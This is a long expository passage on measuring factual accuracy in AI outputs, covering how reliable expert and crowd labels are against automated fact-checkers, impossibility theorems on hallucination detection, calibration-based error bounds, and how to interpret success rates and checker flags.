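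Judges that see the same evidence can make the same errors. The three judges in the YouTube audit read transcripts but did not see the videos, so all of them could wrongly reject a claim supported only by a chart on the screen. When Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for 997 claims, it accepted 62.6% of them, compared with about half before. Similarly, two judges that found Thomas Germain's page about the hot-dog championship could both accept the invented victory. A developer who wants independent checks therefore has to vary the sources as well as the models. How much this would help is unknown, because none of these studies measured how strongly the same judges' errors were correlated with and without web search.

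## How reliable human verdicts are

When a checker disagrees with a human label, researchers usually count the checker as wrong. This makes sense only if people rarely make mistakes, and some benchmarks contain enough wrong labels to change how checkers rank. A few studies have therefore also tested how reliable the human labelers are.

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

A deep research report is a long document that an AI agent writes after searching and reading many sources. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists could check such reports. They recruited PhD students who had each published a peer-reviewed paper as first author in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions about their own specialty. Three AI systems wrote reports answering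 the questions, and the student chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that the results come from only five specialists.

The specialists judged about 40 claims per report against the published literature, not just the sources the report cited. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 whose answers they already knew. They produced them in two ways:

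- **Unsupported claims.** The researchers took real sentences from the reports and inserted errors like those they had seen AI systems make, such as citing the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. They only had to confirm that the change had introduced an error, which is easier than checking an unfamiliar sentence from scratch.
- **Supported claims.** They chose sentences with a citation and a narrow factual content, such as a single statistic. A language model checked that the cited source supported the sentence, and then a person confirmed it.

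The plan was to include one supported claim for every four unsupported ones. The final set had 120 claims with inserted errors, so the other 23 were supported.

The specialists knew the task included hidden tests and their full pay depended on passing them. They reported high confidence in their verdicts but were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims (87 of 143). About a month after the study, the researchers showed the specialists the hidden claims and explained how they made each one. The specialists then agreed with 99.3% of the answers, so a faulty answer key doesn't explain their low accuracy.

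Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%, which is better than the specialists did. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and at most 23 of these can have been about supported claims, so they accepted at least 33 of the 120 inserted errors.

Most of the hidden claims were false, so the 60.8% does not estimate how often specialists are right about ordinary claims. Without the inserted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The specialists would get the observed score if, for example, they correctly judged 21 of the 23 supported claims and 66 of the 120 unsupported ones. At the same rates, they would be right on just over 80% of ordinary claims but would still miss nearly half of the false ones.

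Checking claims is also unusually hard. A report can contain hundreds of them, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. In a pilot study, annotators' attention declined over long sessions. Even a small mismatch in expertise mattered, such as when a specialist in training language models by trial and error checked a report about models that retrieve documents. Adding a second reviewer from a neighbouring specialty helped less than expected, because the second reviewer often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

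### Specialists as auditors

Huang and colleagues then changed the specialists' task. Instead of judging every claim unaided, they ruled on disputes between the existing labels and an automatic checker:

1. The checker gives a verdict on each claim.
2. If its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. A specialist compares this with the case for the current label and accepts the change only if the checker's case is stronger.
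4. The researchers update the labels, and only then score the checker against them.

The specialists did not know how good each checker was, and the researchers warned them that both the checker's verdicts and their own could be wrong. Three audits followed the unaided round, each with a stronger checker.

| Round | Checker | Accuracy of labels on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
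|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the unaided round. The paper also gives the percentage of hidden claims on which the specialist, the checker or both were right. These percentages match the totals for the first audit and correspond to the following counts:

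| Before the audit | Hidden claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Only the checker right | 40 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The audited labels were right on 115 claims, compared with 104 for the checker alone and 87 for the specialists alone. The specialists kept 19 of the 23 correct verdicts that the checker disputed, so they were not simply deferring to it. However, the audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. A different checker can expose some of these shared errors later, and only 13 wrong labels of any kind remained after the third audit.

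The study had no comparison group that looked at the claims again without a checker's help, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time. The researchers also calculated that the final accuracy would have been 76.2% if specialists had ruled on a random quarter of the disputes in each round, and 89.5% if they had ruled on three quarters.

The researchers also tried replacing the human auditor with each of the three checker agents. The auditing agent compared its own verdicts with another checker's and decided between them. In every pairing, the resulting labels were more accurate on the hidden claims than the audited checker was alone. A weak checker auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse. The researchers conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does, so further improvement depends on checkers that find new evidence.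 Human auditors may therefore be replaceable in this task, although the three checkers were closely related. Two ran on GPT-4.1, and two used the same DeepFact-Eval procedure.

### DeepFact-Eval compared with SAFE

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to understand a claim, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It asks detailed questions about each document and searches again if it needs more evidence. SAFE, the earlier checker that searches Google, relies on the short extracts in the search results. The table compares both with GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, on the 621 test claims. All three ran on GPT-4.1. The last column is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

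| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 80% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 75% |

DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's. SAFE flagged slightly more of the unsupported claims, but it also rejected most of the supported ones. A program that accepted every claim would have been about 61% accurate, which is better than SAFE.

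Part of the problem is that support for a claim in a research report is often spread across a document, so a short extract may not contain it. The scoring rule also put SAFE at a disadvantage, because SAFE splits sentences into parts and the researchers counted a sentence as unsupported if it rejected any part. If a true sentence has five parts and SAFE has an 85% chance of accepting each, it accepts the whole sentence only 44% of the time.

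DeepFact-Eval may have had an advantage because it helped produce the labels. It was the checker in two of the three audits, and the specialists often adopted its corrections. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to its checkers' reasoning style. They plan to have experts review the labels again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of them.

The checker also did well on benchmarks built without it. Its accuracy was 84.6% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench. After examining the cases where it disagreed with the labels, the researchers raised their accuracy estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. However, this kind of review can only raise a checker's score, because it excludes claims where the checker and the label are both wrong.

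With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, so a report with 200 claims would cost $232 to check. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and accuracy to 76.3%. Running the full version on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1 raised accuracy to 87.2%.

### Who was right when people and checkers disagreed

Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, compared it in 2024 with the paid annotators who had labelled Min and colleagues' biographies. SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues then checked 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76 and the annotators in 19. If all the shared verdicts were correct, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts and the annotators on about 77%.

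The comparison was uneven because the annotators had checked the facts against Wikipedia, while both SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could search the wider web. An annotator who correctly found no support in Wikipedia could therefore be judged wrong. The annotators were also not experts on the people in the biographies. SAFE improved on one set of human labels for biographies, but its low score on research reports shows that it doesn't do so for every kind of text.

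OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar comparison. OpenAI used a language model with web access, which it calls a grader, to extract claims from answers to typical ChatGPT prompts and check them for factual errors. People independently judged the same claims and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. OpenAI doesn't report how many disagreements it inspected or how often each side was right.

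In both studies, the organisation that built the checker also decided who was right. Neither study checked for errors among the verdicts on which the people and the checker agreed, and *DeepFact* shows that such errors can be common. In its first audit, the specialist and the checker agreed on 80 hidden claims and were both wrong on 16 of them.

### The error rates OpenAI publishes

OpenAI used its grader to compare GPT-5 with older models, with web browsing turned on. A figure in the card from OpenAI gives these results:

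| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 4.5% error rate per claim includes minor errors, while the 4.8% rate per response covers only responses with at least one major error. GPT-5 (thinking) made about 7.5 claims per response, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error, minor or major. Errors probably cluster in certain responses, so the true share may be lower, but it could still be well above 4.8%.

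The grader's mistakes also make the true error rates uncertain. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of correct claims and misses 40% of incorrect ones would measure an error rate of 4.5% if the true rate were 2.6%. A grader that wrongly flags 1% and misses 60% would measure the same 4.5% if the true rate were 9%. Comparisons between models are more reliable, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes on each.

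A model's error rate also depends on the choice of questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 (thinking) gave wrong answers 40% of the time without web access.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, used the same kind of test. With browsing, the thinking version had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and news. Aigazine reports overall error rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. For GPT-5 (thinking), it gives 1.1% and 7.3%, whereas the original card gave 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim rate is about a quarter of the original figure and the response rate is about one and a half times the original, so the tests are probably not comparable. OpenAI warned in its announcement of GPT-5.2 that other models had detected the errors and could themselves be wrong.

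In 2026, OpenAI's cards for its main new models switched to conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The second figure is smaller because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. For example, a model that makes 10 claims per response with a 5% error rate averages 0.5 errors, while one that makes 12 claims with a 4% error rate averages 0.48.

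OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports slightly fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results come from conversations chosen because they tend to produce errors, and OpenAI warns against treating the results as error rates in ordinary use. The newer cards therefore show whether models are improving, but they don't update the 2025 estimates of how often ordinary answers are wrong.

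The new test also depends on what users notice. In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, a 2026 study from Radboud University, most readers missed the errors. A collection of user-flagged conversations will contain few errors of the kind readers overlook.

### Agreement among professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers have more time and experience than ordinary readers, but researchers disagree about how consistent their verdicts are. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) argued that fact-checkers often treat ambiguous political statements as plainly true or false. For example, a politician's claim that a law caused unemployment to fall depends on what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe directly.

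Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from poorly chosen examples, and presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent. Uscinski stood by the original criticism in a response. Consistency alone could not settle the dispute, because fact-checkers, like judge models, can make the same errors as one another.

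*Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared the ratings of two American outlets, PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two outlets rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

A larger comparison found much more agreement. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, and found only one pair of conflicting verdicts after adjusting for minor differences between the rating scales. The two findings are compatible, because such an adjustment removes many of the disagreements between neighbouring ratings that Lim counted. Fact-checkers may agree that a statement is misleading but disagree on whether to call it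 "Half True" or "Mostly False".

When a checker disagrees with a human label, this is stronger evidence that the checker is wrong if the claim is clear. If two professionals would rate a statement differently, a checker that agrees with one of them must disagree with the other.

### What checkers are measured against

These findings lead to an apparent regress. If people make mistakes in the labels used to test checkers, the labels need checking too, but the person or program that checks them can also make mistakes. It might therefore seem impossible to know how accurate a checker is.

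Contrary to the argument's assumption, researchers can test a verdict without comparing it with another verdict of the same kind. One way is to use hidden claims. If researchers change a correctly reported 12% to 21%, they know the new sentence is wrong, whatever a reviewer later decides. People still have to confirm that the original figure was right, but this is much narrower than checking a whole report. New evidence can also correct a label. The newspaper report from May 1986 shows that the Bob Marley Museum didn't open in 1987, even if several annotators had accepted that year.

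Imperfect labels can still be useful. The table shows how often a checker's yes-or-no verdicts would match the labels if the checker's errors were independent of the errors in the labels.

| Accuracy of the labels | Match for a perfect checker | Match for a checker that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 60.8% | 58.6% |
| 90.9% | 90.9% | 82.7% |

The two checkers are about 2 percentage points apart with the weaker labels and about 8 points apart with the stronger ones, so a small test using the weaker labels might not show which checker is better. Even with the stronger labels, a perfect checker would appear to be wrong on 9% of claims. If the checker and the labels tend to share errors, the measured accuracy can instead be too high.

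Testing people and checkers with hidden claims answers the regress, but some uncertainty remains because the test only measures how well they find the kinds of error that researchers thought to insert. Real reports may contain subtler mistakes, or mistakes repeated throughout the literature, that neither a specialist nor a checker would dispute.

People can therefore still be useful in other roles in these tests, despite their mistakes as labellers. Labellers must find and judge the evidence for every claim, and they did this poorly on research reports. Auditors, who choose between cases that someone else has prepared, did much better, although they depended on a checker to raise the right disputes. In ordinary work, auditors may also stop checking carefully when a system is usually right.

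People also set the rules for judging statements. Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if sources backed every part of it and no equally credible source contradicted any part. OpenAI counted only major errors towards its error rate per response. Different rules would have changed the scores even if no labeller or checker had made a mistake. An agent may apply such rules more accurately than a person, but people still have to choose the rules and decide how to interpret ambiguous claims.

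## What the impossibility theorems prove

The checkers described so far all make mistakes, but better ones might not. Some researchers have therefore looked for mathematical limits that no future system could overcome. Their theorems support two conclusions, that language models must make errors and that no program can detect those errors. Each conclusion holds only under particular assumptions.

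### A detector that sees only true statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that learns from true statements and must decide whether a language model can produce false ones. The program is given a list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, where each world is the set of statements that would be true in it. One of these worlds, K, is the real one, but the program is not told which.

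The detector receives only true statements (the set K), one at a time and in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. After each one, the detector gives a verdict on G, the set of everything the language model can produce. The correct verdict is "no hallucinations" if every statement in G is also in K, and "hallucinates" otherwise. The detector can look up whether a statement belongs to G or to any world on the list, but it gets no feedback on its verdicts.

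The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its verdicts are correct from some step onwards. Before then, it may give any finite number of wrong verdicts, and it does not have to be able to determine when it has given the last one.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when a program could identify the real world in the limit from the same evidence. Such a program names a world after each statement and must eventually settle on K, the real one. E. Mark Gold introduced this problem in the 1960s, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists of worlds allow identification.

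### A possible case and an impossible one

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their model with numbers in place of statements. World 1 contains the multiples of 1, world 2 the multiples of 2, and so on. If the real world is world 2, the detector sees the even numbers in some order. A language model that produces multiples of 4 makes no errors, but one that produces multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3, are odd.

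A detector does exist for these worlds under the paper's own definitions, although the paper states that none does. The detector can compute the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If it sees 12, 20 and 6, the divisor falls from 12 to 4 to 2. The divisor can't fall below 2, because every number is even, and it reaches 2 by the time the number 2 appears. The detector therefore settles on the right world and can compare the model's output with it.

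The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, because detection is impossible for other lists of worlds. Suppose every statement has the form "The shop was open on day n". In one world the shop was open every day, and in each other world it was closed on exactly one day. A language model can produce every such statement, so it hallucinates unless the shop was always open. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses worlds of this kind, with whole numbers instead of days.

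An opponent who chooses the order of the evidence can defeat any detector:

1. The opponent lists the days on which the shop was open but leaves out day 1. If this continued forever, the evidence would describe a shop that was closed on day 1, so a successful detector must at some point give the verdict "hallucinates".
2. As soon as it does, the opponent adds day 1 to the list and starts leaving out another day that has not yet appeared.
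3. The detector must eventually give the verdict "hallucinates" again, and the opponent repeats the trick with a new day.

If this goes on forever, every day eventually appears, so the shop was always open and the model makes no errors. Yet the detector has given the wrong verdict infinitely many times, because it has no way to distinguish a day when the shop was closed from one that hasn't come up yet.

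Angluin's condition, which distinguishes the two examples, requires each world to have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world inside it contains in full. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because any world that contains 6 contains all multiples of 6. The world in which the shop was always open has no tell-tale, because any finite list of open days also fits a shop that closed on some other day. Identification also fails for some quite simple collections. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives the example of the collection of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

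### The idea of the proof

The first of the proof's two parts turns identification into detection. The detector runs the identification program and, at step t, checks the first t statements on a list of all possible statements. The verdict is "hallucinates" if any of them is in G but not in the world the program currently outputs. Once the program has settled on K, the detector no longer flags true statements, and it finds any false statement in G when t reaches that statement's place on the list.

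To turn detection into identification, a program considers the first t worlds on the list at step t. It discards any world that lacks a statement the program has already received, then runs the detector on each remaining world as if that world were a language model's output. It picks the first world that passes both tests. A world that contains all of K and something extra always passes the first test, but the detector eventually rejects it because the extra statements are false. Only finitely many worlds come before K, and each eventually fails a test, so the program settles on K.

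### Adding labelled false statements

In Karbasi and colleagues' second theorem, the detector receives every possible statement, correctly labeled true or false. This makes detection possible for every list of worlds. The detector gives the verdict "hallucinates" once it has seen a statement labeled "false" that the model can produce. If the model can produce a false statement, the detector will eventually see that statement and its label.

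Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback is essential for detecting hallucinations, but their theorem gives only limited support for this. The detector in the proof identifies a false statement only once that same statement has been labelled false. Practical checkers, such as probes trained on labelled falsehoods, have to generalise to new statements, which the theorem doesn't address. The proof also doesn't require the labels to come from experts, since a calculator could label arithmetic statements.

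Ordinary language can supply labels too. The true statement "The shop was closed on day 5" shows that "The shop was open on day 5" is false. Suppose the list of statements includes the negation of each one, and every world contains exactly one statement from each pair. Then no world can be a smaller part of another, so Angluin's condition always holds and a detector needs only true statements. Karbasi and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their theorem. The impossibility therefore depends on evidence that omits negative facts. Much real text omits them, since few people write down that an event didn't happen.

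### What follows for a single statement

Karbasi and colleagues consider everything a model can produce, while a user usually wants to know whether one statement, x, is true. They don't treat this case separately, but under their definitions a program can answer "false" until x appears among the true statements, and "true" from then on.

- If x is true, it appears after a finite number of steps, and every later verdict is correct.
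- If x is false, it never appears, and every verdict is correct.

This rule works for every list of worlds, including the one about the shop, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that judges single statements. A similar rule works for any model that can produce only finitely many statements, because all the true ones eventually appear. A chatbot with a maximum answer length is such a model, but it has far too many possible answers for the rule to help in practice.

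A verdict of "true" is final because the evidence contains no errors, but a verdict of "false" may be reversed later because x could be the next statement to appear. If someone stops the program early, it has only checked whether a source contains x. For example, if a model makes 100 claims, 90 of them true, and only 60 of the true ones have appeared when the program stops, it will reject all 10 false claims and 30 true ones. Three quarters of its rejections will be mistaken.

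Evidence that contradicts x can make a verdict of "false" final. Suppose x is "The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987". The simple rule gives the verdict "false" before any evidence arrives, so the verdict alone is no reason to believe that x is false. Once the true statement "The museum opened on 11 May 1986" appears, x is false in every world that fits the evidence, assuming the museum opened only once. In the shop example, no such evidence can arrive, because being open on one day never contradicts being open on another.

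### How the assumptions differ from practice

The theorem assumes unlimited time and computing power, error-free evidence, and statements that are all plainly true or false. It leaves out prompts, and the detector can't search for information. Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detection is messier, so an impossibility in this simple setting suggests that the real task is even harder.

That reasoning works for the assumptions that help the detector, such as unlimited time and clean evidence. Other assumptions make its task harder than a real checker's. The detector must succeed in every world on the list, and one false statement among infinitely many true ones changes the correct verdict. It also can't choose which facts it receives. If it could query a reliable source about any statement, it could check the model's possible outputs one by one and succeed for every list of worlds.

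The theorem places no limit on how often a checker is right about individual statements. A checker with 99% accuracy would be consistent with it, and so would conformal prediction, which is designed to keep a long-run error rate below a chosen level. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a program could detect that a model's share of false statements exceeds some threshold.

### Avoiding errors without detecting them

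Producing true statements can be easier than detecting false ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan about a program that is given true statements and must produce new ones. For every countable collection of worlds (one that can be written as a numbered list), some program eventually stops making errors.

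In the shop example, a program could always name, as a day the shop was open, a day later than any it has seen or named before. The shop was closed on at most one day, so the program makes at most one error, even though it never identifies that day. The program is therefore almost always right, although no detector could judge every possible model in these worlds.

The program may leave out much of what is true. According to Panigrahi and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method could produce a share of the true statements that approaches zero. A later method by Kleinberg and Fan Wei guarantees at least half. No method can guarantee more, because the program can't repeat statements it has already seen as evidence.

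Panigrahi and colleagues also study collections too large to write as a numbered list. For some of these, a program can't avoid making infinitely many errors but can make them increasingly rare. For example, a program that erred only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have an error rate of 10% over its first 100 steps and 0.1% over its first million, and the rate would keep falling towards zero. Other collections force a particular error rate, and for some, an opponent can prevent a program from ever producing a true statement.

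The researchers point out that repetition can make an error rate misleading. If a program makes one true statement 90 times and 10 different false statements once each, its error rate is 10%, but 10 of its 11 distinct statements are false.

### Why calibrated models make errors

Other theorems concern how often a model makes errors after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They show that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training statements whose facts appear exactly once.

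This share matters because it estimates how often further statements will contain facts missing from the training text. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen statements contain a fact that appears only once, about 20% of further statements will probably contain new facts. A model that imitates the training text will also produce claims that aren't in that text about 20% of the time. The text doesn't indicate which of these claims are true, and far more false combinations of person, place and lunch are possible than true ones, so nearly all of these claims will be false.

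Calibration here means that the model produces each kind of text about as often as it occurs in the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training data can produce. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors generalised the result in a 2025 preprint, which Nature published in revised form in April 2026. Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a test in which a classifier must label texts as valid or as errors. Half of the test consists of valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half consists of errors chosen at random. To use a language model as the classifier, they call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that:

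err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is the share of texts it misclassifies in the is-it-valid test, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to texts above the threshold.

Suppose the valid texts are the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally common. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so there are 364,000 possible errors. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and guesses evenly among all 365 dates for the other 200 people. It gives each unknown birthday a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold, so it wrongly classifies 200 of the 1,000 valid texts as errors. Valid texts are half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model is calibrated, so δ is 0. The formula gives an error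 rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because 20% of the model's statements are about birthdays it hasn't learned, and almost all of those are wrong.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold adds at most 1 ÷ (2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1 ÷ |E|, which is at least twice as much. A calibrated model generates texts below the threshold about as often, in total, as they occur in the training distribution. The valid texts among them have a combined probability of at most |V| ÷ |E| under the model, so the rest of the probability below the threshold must fall on errors.

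A version for questions and answers again links errors to facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear exactly once, the paper's formula gives an error rate of at least about 19% for a calibrated model. For national capitals, which appear many times, it gives no useful minimum.

Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to a task. The OpenAI preprint describes DeepSeek-V3 answering "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spelled out the word before answering, correctly counted one. A better model can therefore avoid some errors even when trained on the same facts.

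### How abstaining avoids errors

If the model in the birthday example answers "I don't know" for the 200 unfamiliar people, it makes no errors. The training text contained no such replies, so δ rises to 20%. This lowers the minimum error rate to zero, so the formula still holds. The model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it no longer imitates its training text. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense if it states its confidence accurately.

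Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The OpenAI preprint describes a system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system can always avoid hallucinating, although it isn't very useful.

Errors that a model cannot avoid can still be detectable. The birthday model is wrong about 20% of the time, but a program with an accurate register of births could identify every error. The inequality applies to a classifier built from the model's own probabilities, so it does not limit a checker that has other information.

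A useful model must decline the questions it would get wrong while still answering the others, so it needs some ability to detect its own errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to do this on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows results for models that were not told how the test would score errors. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

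| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method removed between a third and about two thirds of the errors, but it also removed some correct answers from every model. Like other consistency checks, it can't catch errors that a model repeats.

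*No Free Lunch* (Wu et al., 2025) shows that even training data that is entirely true may not be enough for a program to learn to generate without hallucinating. The program also needs suitable assumptions about which sets of facts are possible. The paper proves that learning is possible if these sets are simple enough by a standard mathematical measure.

### Arguments from undecidability

Other arguments use limits on what any computer can calculate. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises two of them. In one, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model can't verify all its answers because its training data are incomplete. They also connect detecting hallucinations to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program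 can do this correctly in every case.

This limit applies to a method that must answer every question of a certain kind, so any particular question may still be answerable. For example, a checker can run a program that counts to ten and confirm that it halts. For harder cases, the checker can answer "I don't know". Incomplete training data also prevent a model from knowing everything, but an outside checker may have the missing information.

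Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as a difference between a model's answers and a computable function that gives the correct ones. They show that language models can't learn every computable function and conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A standard way to prove such a result is to list all the models and construct a function that disagrees with the first model on question 1, the second on question 2, and so on. Every model then makes at least one error.

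A function constructed this way need not resemble geography, medicine or any other subject people ask about. The argument also applies only to models that answer every question, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's database, which replies "I don't know" to any question it has no answer for. Even unavoidable errors could be rare. Karpowicz cites a 2025 result by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

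Karpowicz's own theorems concern how a model combines information from its internal components. When these components compete over the same fact, the model can't meet four conditions at once: report their information truthfully, add no unsupported confidence, use every relevant component and give the best available answer. Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence, so even a correct guess can count as a hallucination, and the theorems don't show that the model's answer must be false. Karpowicz also proves that, under certain conditions, a program can check whether given evidence supports an answer. However, he notes that in the worst case no signal inside the model can certify that the answer is true.

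## What a success rate says about one statement

None of the impossibility theorems rules out a model that is right 95% of the time, or a checker that catches most of its errors. But these rates describe large sets of statements, and a user can't tell from them whether the particular statement they are reading is correct.

### One statement, many success rates

Suppose a chatbot writes that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987. This statement belongs with the chatbot's statements about music, its statements that give a year, and perhaps its statements from long answers. Each of these classes has its own success rate, and so gives a different probability that the statement is true. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when probability is defined as a frequency, and Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations have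 their own versions of it, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief.

The rates can differ widely. Suppose a model with an overall success rate of 95% answers 1,000 questions:

| Questions about | Answers | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known subjects | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Obscure subjects | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All subjects | 1,000 | 951 | 95% |

Someone who asks about an obscure chemist and relies on the overall rate expects one wrong answer in twenty, but two in five answers to such questions are wrong. Questions about obscure subjects account for 40 of the 49 errors.

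Choosing a narrower class helps only while there are enough data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss an example in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 pay. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The chance that Alfred did not pay is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. The most specific class, Canadian boy scouts, has no other members to judge by. (Taken literally, the numbers prove that Alfred paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians make 11 payers unless one person is in both groups. The problem returns if a few more people paid.)

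If a developer divides 3,000 labelled answers into narrow classes, each class soon has too few answers to estimate its success rate precisely. Thirty topics, five types of question and two answer lengths make 300 classes, with an average of ten answers each. If nine of the ten answers in a class are correct, the true rate for that class could easily be 70% or 98%.

### What a flag means

A checker adds information about the particular claim, but as with the automatic judge of Lean translations, a larger share of its flags is mistaken when errors are rare. Take a checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If 5% of claims are false, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged claim is false:

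(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 30%

The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims when the same checker is applied to a better model.

| | 5% of claims false | 1% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| True claims flagged | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Flagged claims that are false | 29.6% | 7.5% |
| Unflagged claims that are false | 1.2% | 0.2% |

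With the weaker model, the checker raises 2.4 false alarms for each error it catches. With the better model, the same checker raises more than 12. For 30% of its flags to still be justified, the checker's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98%. This assumes that it still catches 80% of errors, but it may catch fewer if the better model's remaining errors are subtler.

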